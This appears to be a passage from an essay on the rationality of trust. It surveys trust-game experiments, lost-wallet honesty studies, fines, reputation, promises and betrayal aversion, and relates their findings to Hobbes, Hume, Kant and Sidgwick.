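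Kovacs and her colleagues also looked for generosity by having each participant divide 10 units with a stranger who had no say in the division. The amount people gave away accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in how much they sent as trusters, whereas the return they expected accounted for about 7 per cent. More than half of all sending choices made little sense as a way of earning money, because the sender expected to lose or only break even. Together, the factors the researchers measured left 82 per cent of the variation in amounts sent unexplained.

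The amount people send is a poor measure of how much they trust each other. Someone who sends 5 while expecting 4 back is knowingly making a gift of 1, so sending it doesn't make her a bad judge of character.

### Larger sums, more honesty

Players in laboratory experiments know that researchers are studying them. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues avoided this problem in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019) by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant walked up to the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or police station, said he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a grocery list and business cards with an email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

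Employees contacted the owner about 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing 94.15 dollars.

| Money in the wallet | Employees who contacted the owner (three countries) |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| 13.45 dollars | 61% |
| 94.15 dollars | 72% |

The sensible knave would do the opposite, and most people expect others to behave as he would. Asked to predict the American results, 299 members of the public expected honesty to fall, on average, from 73 per cent to 55 per cent as the sum rose. Academic economists did a little better, predicting almost no change.

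Cohn and his colleagues tested several selfish explanations for why employees were more likely to report a wallet that held more money. Cameras, witnesses and differences between American states' lost-property laws did not account for the pattern. Employees who reported a wallet also returned more than 98 per cent of the money in it. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, and the researchers think that this feeling can grow faster than the temptation to keep it. Employees were also about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner. This suggests that they cared about the owner too.

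Chinese employees reported very few wallets, which started a dispute about what the emails measured. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also tried to recover the wallets. Email rates were similar to the original ones, but they recovered nearly four in five wallets, because many people had kept a wallet safe without writing to its owner. People also returned wallets complete more often if they had held no money. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, from the original team, replied in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* that nobody can take money from a wallet that has none, so the comparison was bound to favour wallets without money. Their simulations showed this bias in 96 per cent of runs even when people were equally honest with both kinds of wallet. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China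 show that studying and promoting civic honesty*, put a code for the messaging app WeChat on their wallets, and 59.3 per cent of employees in Shanghai and Beijing got in touch, compared with 7 per cent of Chinese employees in the original study. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the gap does not measure the effect of the app alone.

The ranking of countries is therefore doubtful, but money in the wallet still made employees more likely to email the owner, and the Chinese replication found the same effect. The wallet experiment is an imperfect model of the standard exchange, because the employee was at work, where looking after lost property may be part of the job, and the owner had not chosen to rely on anyone. The sums were also modest, at most 94 dollars. The result still weakens the advice to be warier whenever the stakes rise, because it shows that for ordinary sums people's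 reluctance to be thieves can rise with the stakes.

### When a threat backfires

Hobbes expected fear of punishment to make people keep their word when generosity would not. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested this with a trust game in which each player had 10 units and the experimenters tripled whatever the truster sent. The truster also stated how much she wanted back. In one version, she could announce beforehand that the trustee would pay a fine of 4 units if he returned less.

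In Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment, trustees returned about 41 per cent of the tripled money when no fine was possible, about 30 per cent when the truster threatened one, and about 48 per cent when she could have threatened one but chose not to. Threats reduced returns most when they backed a greedy demand, and reduced them little when the truster asked for a fair share. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that trustees resent being bullied.

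Hobbes had said that the punishment must be greater than the gain from breaking the covenant, but this fine was usually much smaller. If a truster sent 10 and demanded 20 back, a trustee who returned nothing kept the 20 and paid a fine of 4. A selfish trustee therefore had no reason to meet the demand, and a decent one could feel that paying the fine entitled him to ignore it.

Other experimenters later had chance decide whether a trustee faced the fine, so trustees could learn nothing about the truster from the threat. They reacted in much the same way. Most returned nothing when the fine was small compared with the sum the truster had asked for, and trustees usually returned that sum when the fine was large. This counts against the idea that resentment explains the result. A fine seems to make people weigh it against what they would gain by cheating, and they cheat if it is too small. In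 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported something similar from Israeli day-care centres, where parents were late to collect their children about twice as often after the centres introduced a small fine for lateness.

Hobbes is right, then, about large enough penalties, but experiments also show that a weak penalty can be worse than none. A court that catches one cheat in a hundred and merely makes him repay his victim may be imposing such a penalty.

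Hobbes also treated a court as a substitute for trust, but Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the two work together. They changed players' beliefs about how trustworthy their partners in a repeated game were. When contracts were hard to enforce, the more trusting players gained nothing from their optimism, because their partners exploited it. With better enforcement and the prospect of further dealings, the trusting players settled into profitable trade, while suspicious players in the same conditions did not.

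### Repetition and reputation

Hume thought the prospect of future dealings kept people honest. Economists test this with repeated games that have a fixed chance of ending after each round, decided by a computer. In a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated about 9 per cent of the time when there was only one round, 27 per cent when there was an even chance of another round, and 38 per cent when that chance was three in four.

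Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette later surveyed the experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). They found that players often fail to cooperate even where cooperation would be an equilibrium. Cooperation depends more on whether cooperating is a good choice for someone unsure what the other player will do.

The difference is easy to see with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. If there is a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one, two players who both cooperate until the other defects can expect 5 each. A player who defects at once against such a partner can expect 4.5, so neither gains by defecting. But if a player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate in this way or to defect throughout, she can expect 3.25 from cooperating and 3.5 from defecting, so she defects. The chance of another round has to reach two in three before cooperating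 is the better choice for her, whereas an even chance is enough to sustain cooperation between players who are sure of each other.

The same uncertainty affects A in the standard exchange, though less severely, since she can stop after one loss. She gains 5 in every round if B always shares, and loses 10 once if he cheats. With a three in four chance of another round each time, her expected gain from a reliable B is 20, so she should send her money if the chance that he is reliable is above 1/3, instead of the 2/3 needed in a single exchange. Repetition therefore lowers the confidence A needs, as well as giving B a reason to share.

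Reputation can replace repeated dealings when people have accurate records of each other's past behavior. In a 2004 experiment, Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels set up a computer market in which a buyer could keep 35 units or pay a seller in advance. If the seller shipped the goods, both ended with 50. If not, the buyer ended with nothing and the seller with 70.

| Market | Buyers who paid | Sellers who shipped after payment |
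|---|---|---|
| A new partner each time, no records | 37% | 39% |
| A new partner each time, with the seller's record on view | 56% | 73% |
| The same partner throughout | 83% | 87% |

In one experiment, sellers with a visible record were nearly twice as likely to ship as those without one, although no buyer would meet the same seller again. Reputation, the mechanism Hume described, thus worked between strangers. But the computer kept complete records and nobody could start afresh under a new name, conditions that most gossip does not meet. Buyers also relied on records that existed because earlier buyers had taken the risk, and when everyone waits for somebody else to try a new seller, there are fewer records to read.

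### What does a promise add?

Backward induction implies that promises make no difference. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested this in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). A truster and a trustee each got 5 dollars if the truster stayed out. If she went in, the trustee could take 14 dollars and leave her nothing, or take 10 and have the experimenters roll a die, which gave her a five-in-six chance of 12 dollars and otherwise nothing. The trustee could hide a betrayal, because a truster who got nothing could not tell whether he had taken the 14 dollars or she had lost the roll.

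Without messages, 56 per cent of trusters chose to trust and 44 per cent of trustees chose to roll the die. When trustees could write an anonymous note beforehand, and many of them wrote a promise, the figures rose to 74 and 67 per cent. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) reports a similar experiment in which players exchanged proposals before playing the ordinary trust game. Numerical proposals raised trust or trustworthiness, and adding words raised them more.

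Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people keep promises because they dislike letting others down. When B makes A a promise, she expects more of him. He knows this and would feel guilty if he disappointed her. On this account, a promise affects B's behavior only by raising A's expectations.

In a 2008 paper, Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises to avoid disappointing others or because they care about keeping their word as such. Pairs of players exchanged messages, and he then swapped the partners in half of the pairs. Only the player who had to decide learned of the swap, and he could read the messages his new partner had received from her previous one. If her previous partner had promised her a good outcome, she still expected it, so acting selfishly would disappoint her as much as it would have disappointed his old partner. Players acted generously about 73 per cent of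 the time after their own promise, but only about 54 per cent of the time after somebody else's. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word as such.

This fits Kant's view that a person who has promised is bound, though it does not show that people keep promises for Kant's reasons. Sidgwick could accept the result too, because he thought good faith meant fulfilling expectations that we have intentionally raised ourselves, and in the swapped pairs another player had raised them. Deciding between Kant and Sidgwick requires holding the promise fixed and varying how much the other person expects. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer did something like this in 2017 by changing how confident the person who had received a promise could be of the outcome. Players kept their promises more often when the other person had more reason to rely on them. Together, the two experiments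 suggest that people feel bound by their own word, and more so when somebody is counting on it. This is closer to Sidgwick's account than to either of the simpler theories.

Promises also had a limited effect. Between a quarter and a third of the people who could make one in these experiments still let their partner down. People chose to make these promises when a few dollars were at stake, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would keep a promise that had become ruinous.

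### Do trusters follow the odds?

Under Coleman's betting rule, A should treat trusting B like a lottery with the same chances. *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, tests whether people do this. A truster could keep 10 units, or trust and end with 15 if the trustee shared or 8 if he did not. Each truster stated the lowest share of honest trustees at which she would trust. If the actual share was higher, she trusted, and otherwise she kept her 10. Under these rules, her best answer does not depend on how honest she thinks people are.

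Someone who cares only about average earnings should trust if the chance of a good outcome exceeds 2/7, or 29 per cent. When a lottery decided the outcome, people required a chance of about 37 per cent, which shows ordinary caution about risk. When another person decided, they required about 54 per cent. In a further version, a lottery decided but another player still got 22 if the truster got 8, and people required only about 32 per cent. So they minded losing by another person's choice, and were not simply avoiding an outcome in which somebody else did better. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this betrayal aversion.

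Coleman's rule can accommodate this by counting the extra hurt of betrayal as part of the loss. An answer of 54 per cent implies that a loss of 2 units feels like about 5.9, and 37 per cent for the lottery implies about 2.9. If betrayal adds a fixed hurt of about 3 units, A in the standard exchange needs B to be about 72 per cent likely to share, instead of 67. If betrayal instead doubles the felt loss, whatever its size, she needs 80 per cent.

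In 2008, Bohnet and colleagues found the same aversion to betrayal in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Simone Quercia found in 2016 that many participants had trouble understanding the original question. They made fewer mistakes with a simpler version, but still required better odds to trust a person than to take a lottery, by about the same margin.

In Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning's *Do People Trust Too Much or Too Little?* (2009), students could keep 5 units or pass them to a stranger, who then had 20 and could either return 10 or keep everything. The students expected little more than half of the strangers to share, but roughly four in five did. Yet a clear majority passed on the money, including many who would have refused a lottery at the odds they had estimated, and who therefore trusted strangers more than their own beliefs justified.

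People's low opinion of strangers may come from one-sided experience. In a follow-up, Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed students short films of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one. Students who learned what every stranger had done became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted. This gives some experimental support to D'Cruz's worry that distrust keeps people from finding evidence against it.

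Dunning, Fetchenhauer and others argued in 2014 that people trust anyway because they feel they ought to. Refusing a stranger implies that he is dishonest, and most people are unwilling to imply that about someone who has done nothing wrong. If so, many trusters already act on something like Cohen's moral reason to trust. This might also reconcile the findings with Bohnet and Zeckhauser's, because turning down a particular person might insult him, while naming a threshold for a whole group of trustees insults nobody.

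Some people predict others' behaviour more accurately. The people whom Kovacs and her colleagues surveyed expected to get back about 9 units for sending 5, and the true average was about 9.25. They had just decided what they themselves would return, which may have helped them see the trustee's side. Trusters do not always consider that side. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* reports that they often chose without looking up how much the trustee would gain by betraying them, though backward induction starts from that figure. When another group of experimenters used a questionnaire to make trusters think through the game strategically, the trusters invested no less.

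### How often does trusting pay?

The games have different payoffs, so the table shows what a truster got back on average for every 10 units she risked. Anything over 10 is a profit.

| Game | Average return on 10 |
|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, first group | 9.0 |
| The same game, after players saw earlier results | 12.1 |
| Johnson and Mislin's average, if the money triples | 11.1 |
| Kovacs and colleagues, when the truster sends half | 18.5 |
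| Fehr and Rockenbach, no fine possible | 12.3 |
| Fehr and Rockenbach, fine threatened | 9.0 |
| Fehr and Rockenbach, fine possible but not threatened | 14.4 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, no messages | 8.8 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, messages from the trustee | 13.4 |
| Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, no records | 5.6 |
| Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, sellers' records on view | 10.4 |
| Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, same partner throughout | 12.4 |
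| Fetchenhauer and Dunning | about 16 |

The expected return from trusting someone known only to be a stranger ranges from a heavy loss to a large profit, depending on the game and the people. Letting players make promises turned a loss into a profit in one laboratory, and a visible record did the same in another, while threatening a small fine turned a profit into a loss.

The standard exchange is less favourable to A than most of these games, because the money only doubles. If B returned 37 per cent of the 20 that A's money became, she would get back 7.4 and lose. If he returned 37 per cent of all 30 he holds, as the trustees in the six-country study did, she would get 11.1 and gain a little. Since B must return either 15 or nothing, A gains on average only if more than two in three Bs share. The share of honest trustees was 39 per cent in Bolton's market without records, 44 per cent in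 Charness and Dufwenberg's game without messages, and about 80 per cent in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's. The experiments therefore give A no single figure for strangers in general, but she has reason to ask whether B has made a promise and whether anyone has kept a record of how he behaved before.

The experiments also correct the backward induction's premise that B cares only about money. Many trustees plainly care about other things too, so returning money gets them what they want and is not a mistake. The results partly support Hume's claim that most people recoil from treachery, though a large minority of trustees in 1995, 12 of 28, returned a dollar or less.

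Those 12 went home with more money than the trustees who shared. Experiments can show which promises, fines or records would have reduced their number, but not that they reasoned badly. Hobbes's Foole could accept every figure in the table and still ask why the majority's behaviour should matter to him. A Kantian could also accept that only 44 per cent kept faith and hold that the other 56 per cent had no good reason to break it. The figures matter more directly to A, because whether it is rational for her to send the money depends partly on how many Bs will return it.
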